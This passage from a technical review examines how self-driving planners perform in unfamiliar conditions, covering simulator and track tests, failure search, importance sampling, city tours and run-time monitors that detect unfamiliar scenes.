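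On average, the success rate fell by 22.8 per cent of its original value. A program with hand-written rules and full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them could be driven. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended that program to handle the new situations, so its result does not show how well hand-written rules work in situations they were not written for.

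Vision-language training did not reliably prevent a drop in performance on the altered routes. SimLingo had the highest Bench2Drive driving score in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), but its success rate fell by 31 per cent on those routes. Orion's fell by only 12 per cent, the smallest relative drop, but it already failed on almost half of the standard routes.

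The type of alteration mattered more. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined driving score and success rate into one figure for the four strongest models. That figure fell by 7 per cent when the car only had to slow or stop for something that looked unusual, by 34 per cent when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54 per cent when it had to do something rare in training, such as wait at a fully blocked road.

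Some failures show how narrow the learned rules were:

- All four models drove into a wall across the road, which in most versions carried a large photograph of a road. TransFuser++ hit it as well, despite its lidar.
- PlanT 2.0 had a perfect score at a construction site until the researchers removed the traffic cones. It then scored zero, although it still received the exact position of every remaining object.
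- SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of the tests with a group of people walking along its lane. Its language output often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

PlanT 2.0's failure is especially informative because faulty perception cannot have caused it. The model had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones, but not to avoid whatever blocks the lane.

### Planners in five new cities

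*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu et al., 2026) tested planners that receive object positions and a map instead of camera images. The planners had been trained or tuned on nuPlan, whose recordings come from American cities and Singapore. They were then tested without adaptation in 1,182 scenarios from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco, many with dense crowds of pedestrians and cyclists.

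The new scenarios come from drone recordings. A recording from a car omits anyone hidden from the car's sensors, so a simulated car that takes a different path may drive through a space where a pedestrian really stood. A drone's view from above avoids most of these omissions.

The scores below are out of 100. As in NAVSIM, a serious violation reduces a scenario's score to zero. In the standard mode, other road users repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive mode, nearby vehicles follow a simple car-following rule. The last column shows scores in the familiar cities under the strongest drifting disturbance to the car's steering and acceleration.

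| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | New cities, reactive | Familiar cities, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 49.4 | 42.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.4 | 52.9 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, then rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
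| Recorded human | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 71.6 | – |

In reinforcement learning, a planner drives in a simulator, and training makes the actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. CaRL, which was trained this way, lost 23 per cent of its score in the new cities, while PlanTF and Diffusion Planner lost about 60 per cent. Diffusion Planner scored 21.5 in Munich, but the move to Europe does not fully explain the drop, because the planner also scored only 36.8 in San Francisco, where CaRL scored 86.5.

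CaRL's lead came mainly from getting further along the route. It made 83 per cent of the human driver's progress, while the others made 36 to 50 per cent. It avoided at-fault collisions in 89 per cent of scenarios, the same share as the rule-based PDM-Closed. In reactive traffic it avoided them in 84 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for PDM-Closed. An at-fault collision in one scenario out of nine is far from safe driving, even though these scenarios were unusually crowded.

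Two features of the test also weaken the comparison. First, CaRL was the only reinforcement-learning planner, and its reward closely resembles the score. Second, Canevaro and colleagues loosened several limits for the new cities, such as allowing a car to stray 3 m outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 m. They did this because the strict limits had cut the human drivers' score from about 90 to 65. Under the original limits, the planners' scores would probably have fallen further.

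### Compounding errors under disturbed control

In the disturbance test, which shows how small errors accumulate, Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to each steering and acceleration command. The errors were independent from step to step in one version and drifted in the other, where each lasted roughly half a second, as a gust of crosswind might.

At the strongest setting, PlanTF's score in familiar cities fell from 84.3 to 52.0 with independent errors and to 42.7 with drifting ones. The drifting errors did more harm even though they were typically half as large at any moment, with a standard deviation of σ/√(2θ) = σ/2 (θ = 2 per second), compared with σ for the independent errors. Drifting errors push the car the same way for many steps, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

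In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in its lane. CaRL's training had included recovering from errors, because reinforcement learning makes a planner try imperfect actions and continue from the result. The imitation planners had also been trained on artificially disturbed positions, a remedy that ChauffeurNet introduced, but this did not prevent the problem.

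### Learning a new city from its map

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used reinforcement learning to adapt a planner before it enters a new city. Their method, NOMAD, works from maps and object positions and does not use camera images. For a move from Boston to Singapore it has five steps:

1. Train a planner to imitate human drivers in 3,200 recorded Boston scenarios.
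2. Divide a lane-level map of Singapore into segments and place vehicles on the lanes at random, with plausible speeds and spacing. Give each vehicle a goal farther along its route.
3. Let copies of the planner drive all the vehicles at once, which researchers call self-play. A vehicle earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
4. Adjust the planner so that rewarded actions become more likely, but penalise it for departing from the Boston planner's behaviour.
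5. Repeat for a billion steps, about 72 hours of computing on one A100 processor, and choose among the versions saved along the way.

The penalty in step 4 keeps the driving humanlike, since the reward alone says nothing about smoothness or manners. It is 0.08 times the average of

Σ p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the Boston planner's probability for action a and q(a) is the adapted planner's. If the Boston planner split its choice 90 to 10 between two actions, the sum would be 0 for an unchanged planner, 0.37 for one that split it evenly and 1.76 for one that reversed the odds.

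The unadapted Boston planner reached its goal within nine seconds in 42 per cent of the Singapore tests. The best adapted versions did so in 87 to 94 per cent and also moved more like local drivers. A planner that imitated 3,200 recordings from Singapore succeeded in only 55 per cent. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36 to 0.9 per cent of the tests, and those involving a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent.

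The change from right-hand to left-hand traffic explains little of the Boston planner's original problem in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that traffic kept right, the planner's success rose by less than 2 points. Self-play improved the results in Singapore much more when it included the Singapore map than when it used only Boston's roads.

The jump from 42 to over 90 per cent nevertheless overstates how much NOMAD helps a planner adapt to an unfamiliar city. The imitation planner succeeded in only 56 per cent of tests in Boston, so the move to Singapore lowered its success rate by about 14 points. The rest of the gain is an improvement on a planner that was weak even in the city where it was trained.

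The test was also fairly forgiving. All the vehicles in the main test ran the same planner, and success was lower when the surrounding traffic replayed human recordings. A vehicle only had to reach its goal to count as successful, and the simulator let vehicles continue after a collision, so some successes may include collisions. The method also used some local driving data. Wang and colleagues estimated traffic density and speed limits from Singapore recordings, although an operator could get both from other sources.

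### Which remedies agree across studies

Frozen foundation models made planners more robust to changes in appearance, both in VISTA and in the open-loop tests on repainted scenes. This agreement is fairly convincing because the tests used different planners, data and measures. It does not extend to unfamiliar behaviour, where SimLingo's vision-language training helped little.

Closed-loop practice also helped in more than one study. NOMAD provides the clearer evidence because it compares the same network before and after practice, whereas CaRL differs in several ways from the planners it was compared with. CaRL did well in Germany without practice on German roads, but in NOMAD, practice in Boston was a poor substitute for practice in Singapore, so it remains unclear how much a planner needs the new city's map during training.

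A simplified view of the scene is a less certain remedy. Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a planner on simulated city streets and roundabouts in Parma, using an overhead drawing of the road and vehicles as input. They then tested it on motorways and unseen streets. The collision rate was 2.75 per cent on these new roads and 3.75 per cent on familiar streets, so the change apparently did not increase collisions. They attribute this to the overhead view, which removes irrelevant visual detail.

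But PlanT 2.0 and the planners in *Shift & Drift* also received object positions, and their scores still fell sharply. The Parma result is more likely due to motorways having no tight turns and few junctions. The Parma planner did have more trouble keeping to the centre of the lane at motorway speed. Its view also ended 96 m ahead, only 5 m more than the distance it would need to stop from 90 km/h on a wet road with a half-second delay.

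### How well simulators match real cars

None of these generalisation studies repeated its tests in a real car, and their simulators leave out different parts of reality. CARLA's computer-drawn scenes look artificial, which *REAP* (2026) identifies as an obstacle to moving a trained system directly to a vehicle. VISTA's images come from real roads, but an episode lasts only a few seconds. The simulators used for *Shift & Drift* and NOMAD supply object positions without the errors a real perception system would make, and NOMAD's simulator does not model tyres or steering.

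Newer simulators narrow some of these gaps. HUGSIM rebuilds recorded streets as three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera views as the car moves. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) used 345 HUGSIM scenarios to test a planner trained on much simpler images. *DriveE2E* (2025) added detailed copies of 15 real junctions to CARLA, with 800 traffic scenarios taken from roadside sensors. Because this traffic is recorded, it moves more realistically but does not react to the car.

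Direct comparisons with real driving are encouraging but cover ordinary conditions. *Sim2Val* (2025) took events such as bends, junctions and stops from road tests of an end-to-end system. It replayed two seconds of each recording, then let the system drive for eight seconds in simulation. Measures such as the distance from the lane centre correlated highly with those from the real car. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) put two steering systems trained in simulators into openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance product, and about 500 people used them over roughly two months. The drivers were supervising, so the trial shows that systems trained this way can work on real roads, but not how they would handle unexpected situations without a driver's help.

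Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is doubtful for a system trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA only because the graphics are unfamiliar. The claim is more reasonable for the models they tested, which drove well on CARLA's standard routes but failed when a few cones were removed.

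## Searching for failures in simulation, on test tracks and in unfamiliar cities

In most of the simulation studies above, researchers chose each change to the environment by hand. Software can search through far more changes for those that make a driving system fail, without waiting for rare crashes on the road. Physical tests can then show whether a real car has the same weakness.

### From a description to a runnable case

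Scenario-based testing judges a system by how it handles chosen situations instead of by the miles it has driven, and regulators have adopted it too. Markus Maurer and his co-authors proposed three levels of description in 2018. Here they are for a cut-in on a wet freeway:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional: a situation in words | On a wet freeway, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the automated car |
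| Logical: parameters with ranges | Automated car at 25 to 33 m/s, other car 0 to 15 m/s slower, gap of 5 to 60 m, friction of 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Concrete: one value for each parameter | 30 m/s, 10 m/s slower, 25 m, 0.45 |

Only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator or on a track. Suppose the other car keeps its speed and the automated car's brakes take hold after τ seconds. To avoid a collision, the automated car must lose the speed difference Δv within the rest of the gap s, which requires a deceleration of

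a = Δv² / (2(s − Δv τ))

If the car starts braking after half a second, the concrete case requires a deceleration of 2.5 m/s². The car can avoid a crash even on the wet road from the earlier stopping-distance example, which allowed about 4 m/s². With a gap of 15 m it would need 5 m/s², which is possible on the dry road but not on the wet one. The most informative cases on the wet road have gaps slightly above 17.5 m, where a good system just avoids the collision and a slower one does not.

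Testing every combination of parameters soon becomes impractical. Six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete cases, which would take a simulator running in real time 231 days at 20 seconds per case. Adding a car behind, with its own gap and speed, raises the number to 100 million and the time to 63 years. Parallel computers can handle that many cases, but not the number that arises when every vehicle in traffic keeps making decisions. If eight nearby vehicles each choose among 33 actions, they have about 1.4 trillion joint choices at every step.

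Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, kept the number of test cases small by describing each cut-in with only the gap and the speed difference. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and compared the deceleration each possible test case requires with the deceleration human drivers had used. High-risk cases require harder braking than 99 per cent of the recorded cut-ins did. The researchers excluded cases beyond anything a recorded driver had managed, which left 36 cases to run three times each.

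The test put Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulated city traffic in daylight and dry weather. It covered 14 skills, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once. It passed 6. Autoware never hit a car that cut in, although it usually overreacted. But it collided in 71 per cent of runs where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane, and in 79 per cent of runs where a pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk.

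*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper on method, defends testing such ordinary skills, citing a finding that over 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test the basics, but it does not show that unusual conditions are safe, because fleets may drive far less than a tenth of their miles in them.

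### Searching for near-crashes

Most concrete cases are not dangerous, so an optimiser searches for the ones that are. It runs one case, records how close the cars came to colliding, changes the parameters slightly and runs the new case. A common measure of closeness is the time to collision, which is the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed.

Simulated annealing, one such method, keeps every change that makes the case more dangerous. It also keeps some changes that make it safer, because otherwise it could get stuck at a case that is only slightly worse than its neighbours. If a change raises the shortest time to collision by Δ, the method accepts it with probability

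e^(−Δ/T)

where T starts high and falls during the search. For a change of half a second, the probability is 61 per cent when T is 1 second and below 1 per cent when T is 0.1 seconds.

*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used a form of simulated annealing to search for failures of Baidu's Apollo driving software in logical scenarios taken from reconstructed Chinese crashes. The search covered 97 per cent of the crash scenarios and 92 per cent of the near-crash scenarios, considerably more than random testing. Zhou gives a combined coverage of 84 per cent, which is lower than either figure, so the combined measure must include something else.

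An optimiser can easily find crashes that nobody could have avoided, such as when a car cuts in 3 m ahead and brakes fully. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, searches for the most probable crash instead. At each time step, a search program chooses small disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's pace or an error in a sensor reading. The program receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less likely disturbances. A crash that requires two movements, each with a probability of 1 in 100, scores better than one that requires a single movement with a probability of 1 in a million, because it is a hundred times as likely. In 2018, Mark Koren and his co-authors applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

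### Estimating a crash rate from dangerous cases

Finding a failure does not show how often it would occur on the road. Importance sampling can estimate that. The tester runs dangerous cases much more often than they occur naturally, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ c_i × P(x_i) / q(x_i)

n is the number of tests, and c_i is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(x_i) is the probability of case x_i in real traffic, and q(x_i) is its probability in the test.

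Suppose a hard cut-in occurs on 1 in 10,000 real trips, but the tester includes one in half of 1,000 simulated trips. Each trip with a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of these trips end in a crash and none of the others do, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 crash per 100,000 trips. Observing 50 crashes without this method would take about 5 million trips.

If hard cut-ins are five times as common in another city, the tester can change the weights and get a new estimate of about 5 per 100,000 trips without running another test. But if nobody has measured the new frequency, the estimate will be five times too low, and more tests will not correct it.

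The method also depends on the tester knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car in the example also crashes on 1 in 100,000 trips without a cut-in, perhaps because of an odd shadow. The 500 ordinary trips would very probably include no such crash, and the estimate would then be half the true rate. If they did include one, its weight of about 2 would raise the estimate roughly 200-fold. In theory the estimate is correct on average as long as the test can produce every possible crash, but a short test may still give a misleading answer.

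In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to control when simulated traffic behaves dangerously. Most of the vehicles behave like recorded human drivers, but the network sets the probability that the one posing the greatest threat will make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden lane change. To weight each test, the software multiplies together the ratios of natural to test probabilities at every step. Shuo Feng and Henry Liu, who formulated the curse of rarity, applied their remedy for it by training the network only on dangerous steps. In a related task, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps.

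The table below compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent. In the track tests, a real car running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles.

| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
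| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

The figures for the two-lane highway are the most convincing, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and got a matching crash rate. Nobody could drive a real car through 25 million tests, so the track comparisons rely on a calculation. The track results are also the most likely to be skewed by a short test missing a rare crash.

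Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with results from ordinary simulated traffic. Whether they agree with results from a real road depends on the recordings used to build the traffic model. The researchers varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so their method could not have found a failure caused by rain, though they say weather could be added with enough data.

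The same group has continued this work with an open simulator, described in *TeraSim* (2025). The simulator supplies the traffic, CARLA supplies the physics, and Autoware drives the car. In a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They do not expect this research software to match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

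To check the traffic model, Liu and colleagues compared its simulated human drivers with Michigan's crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times, with a similar mix of crash types. This supports the model for traffic among human drivers, but is weaker evidence of how people would react to a driverless car that behaves strangely. In the tests, Autoware did behave strangely, stopping unexpectedly in certain roundabouts. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

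### Generated worlds

Waymo's World Model generates what a vehicle's cameras and lidar would record in a simulated scene. In February 2026, Waymo showed it producing a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, which a traffic simulator cannot easily do. Waymo built the model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and trained it further to produce lidar data. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, the World Model can draw on events that Waymo's own fleet has never recorded.

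Engineers can control a scene by describing it in words, moving the lanes and other road users, or changing the simulated car's actions. Changing the actions lets them replay a real encounter in which the car gave way and see what would have happened if it had continued. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive.

Developers can check the realism of common scenes by generating a copy of a recorded drive and comparing the two, or by running the same perception software on both and counting how often its detections differ. Neither check works directly for an event that nobody has recorded. Waymo describes the dashcam conversions as its most realistic scenes because they start from real footage, but a dashcam doesn't record lidar, so the model has to generate the lidar data. The lack of real lidar data could matter a lot in a flood, because still water reflects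 much of a laser pulse away from the sensor.

Waymo's announcement includes many videos but does not measure how closely the generated scenes match real sensor data or report how often the driving system failed in them. It is evidence that Waymo can simulate rare events, but not that its cars can handle them. Engineers can investigate a failure in a generated flood, but a success may only mean that the generated water was too easy to detect. The model also does not give a probability for each scene, so engineers cannot use importance sampling to estimate a crash rate from the results.

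### Track tests of whole cars

A track test includes the real sensors, tyres and brakes. In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested 36 driver-assistance models on a closed section of real highway and on city roads. The 15 staged hazards included roadworks with trucks at night, sudden lane changes and a child running into the road. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives these results:

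| | Hazards | Models | Tests | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 6 | 36 | 183 | 44 (24%) |
| City | 9 | 26 | 233 | 103 (44%) |

The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reports 216 crashes, but that figure is 36 cars multiplied by 6 hazards. Based on the highway counts, there were at most 139 failures.

Luo (2025), in *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*, reports that 47 per cent of the cars avoided the trucks at the night roadworks and 58 per cent stopped for the child. Fifteen models passed none of the six highway tests, while the Tesla Model 3 and Model X each passed five. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet*, the Model 3 failed only the wild boar test and the Model X failed only the construction zone test.

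Elon Musk said that Tesla had achieved this without any local training data. If true, it would be a notable example of transfer to a new country, but outsiders cannot verify the claim. The test also did not include matching runs in a country where Tesla has training data, so it does not measure how much performance dropped in the new country.

Each car had only one attempt at each hazard, so most of the ranking is unreliable. A car with a one-in-three chance of passing each highway test would pass three or more of the six about 32 per cent of the time, and one or none about 35 per cent. Two equally good cars could easily finish far apart. The low overall pass rate is more dependable because it covers 416 tests.

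Critics said that Dongchedi had used different speeds and following distances for different models, and some alleged that testers had interfered or blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had standardised the conditions and that the results applied only to the hazards tested. CryptoRank reported that HIMA, the car alliance led by Huawei, declined to comment on the "so-called test". An executive at Voyah, a carmaker that did not take part, said the results showed an industry-wide weakness in recognising unusual obstacles.

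The American motoring association AAA (2025) drove cars at 40 km/h towards a dummy of an adult crossing the road. At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 60 per cent of runs, up from none in 2019, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. Carscoops reports that a Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in every run and a Tesla Model 3 in four out of five.

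AAA then dressed the dummy in the reflective clothing that roadside workers wear. Some cars did better at night, but others failed to detect the dummy at all, and a Honda Accord hit it in all five runs. Clothing that helps human drivers see a person can evidently make that person harder for a detection system to recognise. This may be because people in such clothing are rare in the training data, but the tests did not examine the cause.

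Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, includes "robustness layers" in its 2026 tests. These repeat a standard test with a change such as darkness, glare, rain or a different path for the other vehicle. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measured how some of the layers affected a production camera and radar at a test track. Darkness greatly reduced how often the camera detected the target but had little effect on the radar. In most tests with a crossing car, neither sensor detected it early enough to be useful, partly because neither had a wide enough view to the side.

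They conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by adjusting control software rather than buying better sensors. That seems optimistic given the camera's results at night, and their tests did not include rain or fog. Euro NCAP generally uses manufacturers' data from public roads to assess such conditions. AAA tested driver assistance in simulated rain on a track, and Butcher (2021), in *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions*, reports considerably worse performance. However, those cars are now at least five years old.

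Perez and colleagues also point out a problem with using track tests to see how cars react to unfamiliar objects. Detection networks learn from real people and cars, but track tests use dummies designed to look like them to a sensor. If testers change a dummy's colour or shape and the car fails to react, the car might still have recognised a real person who looked like that.

Carmakers can also prepare for a published test. AutoConnectedCar's *Tesla's Model Y Passes New Federal Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in 2026 the Model Y passed the updated American tests, which include braking for pedestrians in set situations by day and night. A pass shows that the car can handle those situations, but it is weaker evidence of how the car would handle hazards that the carmaker did not know in advance.

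### Supervised drives in unfamiliar cities

Developers also test their systems in unfamiliar cities. In 2025, Wayve drove one model in 90 cities in 90 days, without detailed maps or retraining. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) says the cars drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision. By February 2026, Wayve (2026) claimed to have driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan.

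Wayve calls these drives "zero-shot", which seems to mean that it did not tune the model for each city. That is a weaker claim than driving well in places absent from the training data. Only about 13 of the first 90 cities (14 per cent) were absent from Wayve's data. For another 47 per cent, Wayve had a small amount of data from carmakers or other fleets, and its own fleet had already driven in most of the rest.

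Wayve has not published how often the supervisors took over, so the tour does not show how reliably the model drove. The 10,000 hours also average only 111 per city. Even if a supervisor never had to prevent a crash in a city with that much driving, the rule of three would only show that such interventions were probably needed less than once every 37 hours.

When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, its system performed poorly at first. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports a fivefold improvement after training on 100 hours of American driving and a 40-fold improvement after another 400 hours. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve collected the 500 hours in eight weeks and says performance then approached its British level. UKTN (2025) reports that in Japan the cars drove on the first day and their performance doubled within a month on the company's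 internal measure.

These figures suggest that a few hundred hours of local driving can make a large difference, which is consistent with the improvement that Li and colleagues got from 20 local scenes. But Wayve has not published the starting values. If its first American drives needed an intervention every mile, a 40-fold improvement would mean one every 40 miles. A supervised system would be useful at that rate, but a driverless one would need far fewer interventions.

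Nissan plans to use Wayve's software in a van in Japan by March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that the system is the "most advanced" but that it is hard to see how it makes decisions. Waymo starts with supervised driving in new places. In Tokyo, crew members from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu operate its cars while the system adapts to local roads, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo details supervised autonomous robo-taxi trials in Tokyo*.

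### Conditions that nobody has described

The parameters in the wet-freeway example include speed, gap and friction, but not spray. A truck that cuts in on a wet road can throw up enough water to hide its brake lights from a camera. An optimiser could run all 100 million cases without finding this failure, and importance sampling would leave it out of the crash rate. A track test would reveal it only if someone thought to use a truck and a wet surface. A generated world might include spray because many videos of trucks in rain show it, but an engineer would still have to request a scene with a truck in rain.

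Driving on public roads can reveal hazards that nobody thought to list, but rare ones appear only as often as they naturally occur. At an average of 30 mph, Wayve's 10,000 hours would cover 300,000 miles. A hazard that occurs once per million miles would have had only a 26 per cent chance of appearing at least once over that distance.

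## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back safely

Tests before deployment cannot cover every hazard, so a self-driving system must also detect trouble while driving. A run-time monitor is software that continually checks whether the system can probably handle the current situation. If not, the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or alerting a person who can help.

### Kinds of monitor

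An early kind of monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Because the network learns from ordinary driving, it usually rebuilds a familiar street well and an unfamiliar one badly. The monitor raises an alarm when the difference between the two images, called the reconstruction error, passes a threshold. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested such a monitor, SelfOracle, in 72 simulations. SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal driving. But the error is measured over the whole image, so a small object on the road may hardly change it.

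Other monitors compare features, the hundreds of numbers that a network calculates to summarise an image. The simplest version measures the angle between the new image's features, f, and the average features of the training images, m:

similarity = (f · m) / (|f| |m|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. More elaborate versions estimate how densely the training images cluster around f. Feature-based monitors tend to give steadier results than reconstruction error when the weather changes or someone tampers with the image.

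An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task. Their outputs usually agree in situations the training data covered and may disagree elsewhere, so disagreement can signal an unfamiliar situation.

A monitor can also check the planned path for a likely collision or a departure from the road. This can catch a bad plan in a familiar scene, which a check on the image alone would miss. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) similarly includes deliberately damaged driving networks in its tests, because a system can fail without any change in the weather. A path check still depends on perception, so a path straight over a mattress looks safe if the system has not detected the mattress.

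Language models can assess whether the parts of a scene make sense together. In Koopman's example of a construction worker holding a stop sign, a model might recognise that the worker is directing traffic because it has learned about roadworks from text rather than driving data. But large models can be slow and can make mistakes. BLIP-2 needed more than two seconds per decision in the VISTA tests, and SimLingo described vehicles that were not there. These models are better suited to situations where the car has time to wait than to emergency braking.

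### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used an ensemble both to detect an unfamiliar scene and to choose a path through it. Their method, robust imitative planning, works as follows:

1. Train several copies of an imitation network, each from a different random starting point and on a different random sample of the recordings. Each copy learns to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to take a given path in a given scene.
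2. In a new scene, let every copy score each candidate path. The score is the logarithm of the estimated likelihood, so a higher score is better.
3. Judge each path by its lowest score, and add a term that rewards paths ending near the goal.
4. Choose the path with the highest total.
5. Calculate the variance of the copies' scores for that path. A high variance means that the scene is probably unfamiliar.

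Steps 2 to 4 amount to choosing the path y that maximises

min_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(G | y)

where x is the scene, q_k is the likelihood estimated by copy k, and G is the goal.

Suppose three copies trained on right-angled crossings score three paths at their first roundabout, and all the paths end equally close to the goal. The numbers here are invented:

| Path | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
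|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the central island | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Round the island the wrong way | −9 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Round the island the right way | −5 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

The car would drive across the island if it used only copy 1's scores, and would go round the wrong way if it used the average. If it compares the paths by their lowest scores, it picks the correct one, which no copy rates highest but none rates as very unlikely.

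Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA routes with road shapes missing from the training town. The networks had learned from CARLA's automatic driver. The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination without a violation.

| How the planner chose | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
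| Highest score in the ensemble | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Lowest score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% |

The poor results for the highest score show that using several networks is not enough if the planner combines their scores badly. The evidence that pessimism works better than averaging is much weaker. The two rules differed by only two successful runs out of 50 at roundabouts, and averaging did better on hills.

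Even the best version failed at most roundabouts. The method can find a good path only if the copies give it a reasonable score, and all of them had trained on the same town, which had no roundabouts. Copies that share a gap in their training can also give a bad path similarly high scores, and the low variance then hides the problem.

Filos and colleagues also recorded the variance four seconds before each of 50 crashes and found it a useful warning sign, unlike the likelihood from a single network. In another version, the car signalled for an expert's help when the variance passed a threshold, then learned from the expert's driving, although a driverless taxi has no expert on board. The car's success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs many of them and may lose what it learned before.

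In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues later presented a monitor that predicted planning errors better than ensemble variance did. They ranked recorded scenes by predicted error and replaced the planner's path with the human driver's, starting with the highest predicted error. A good ranking removes the largest errors early. For the planner PlanTF, the average error over the whole process was 0.293 m when scenes were ranked by ensemble variance, 0.263 m with their monitor and 0.239 m with a perfect ranking. Their monitor also did better than ensemble variance with the three other planners they tested.

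### Recent evaluations of monitors

Keser and colleagues tested monitors built on four vision foundation models. They calculated features for the training images of Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, and used five methods to model how those features were distributed. They set each monitor's threshold so that it accepted 95 per cent of new, ordinary Cityscapes images, which means a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Their FPR95 score is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor also accepted at that threshold. It counts whole images, unlike the pixel-level FPR95 used for unknown objects.

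The table compares two of the foundation models, Grounding DINO and CLIP. Both use a normalising flow, a reversible network that converts features into a bell-shaped distribution so the monitor can calculate a density.

| Unfamiliar images | Missed with Grounding DINO | Missed with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | 16% | 37% |
| Objects added by an image generator | 2% | 43% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 67% |
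| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 21% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night scenes | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

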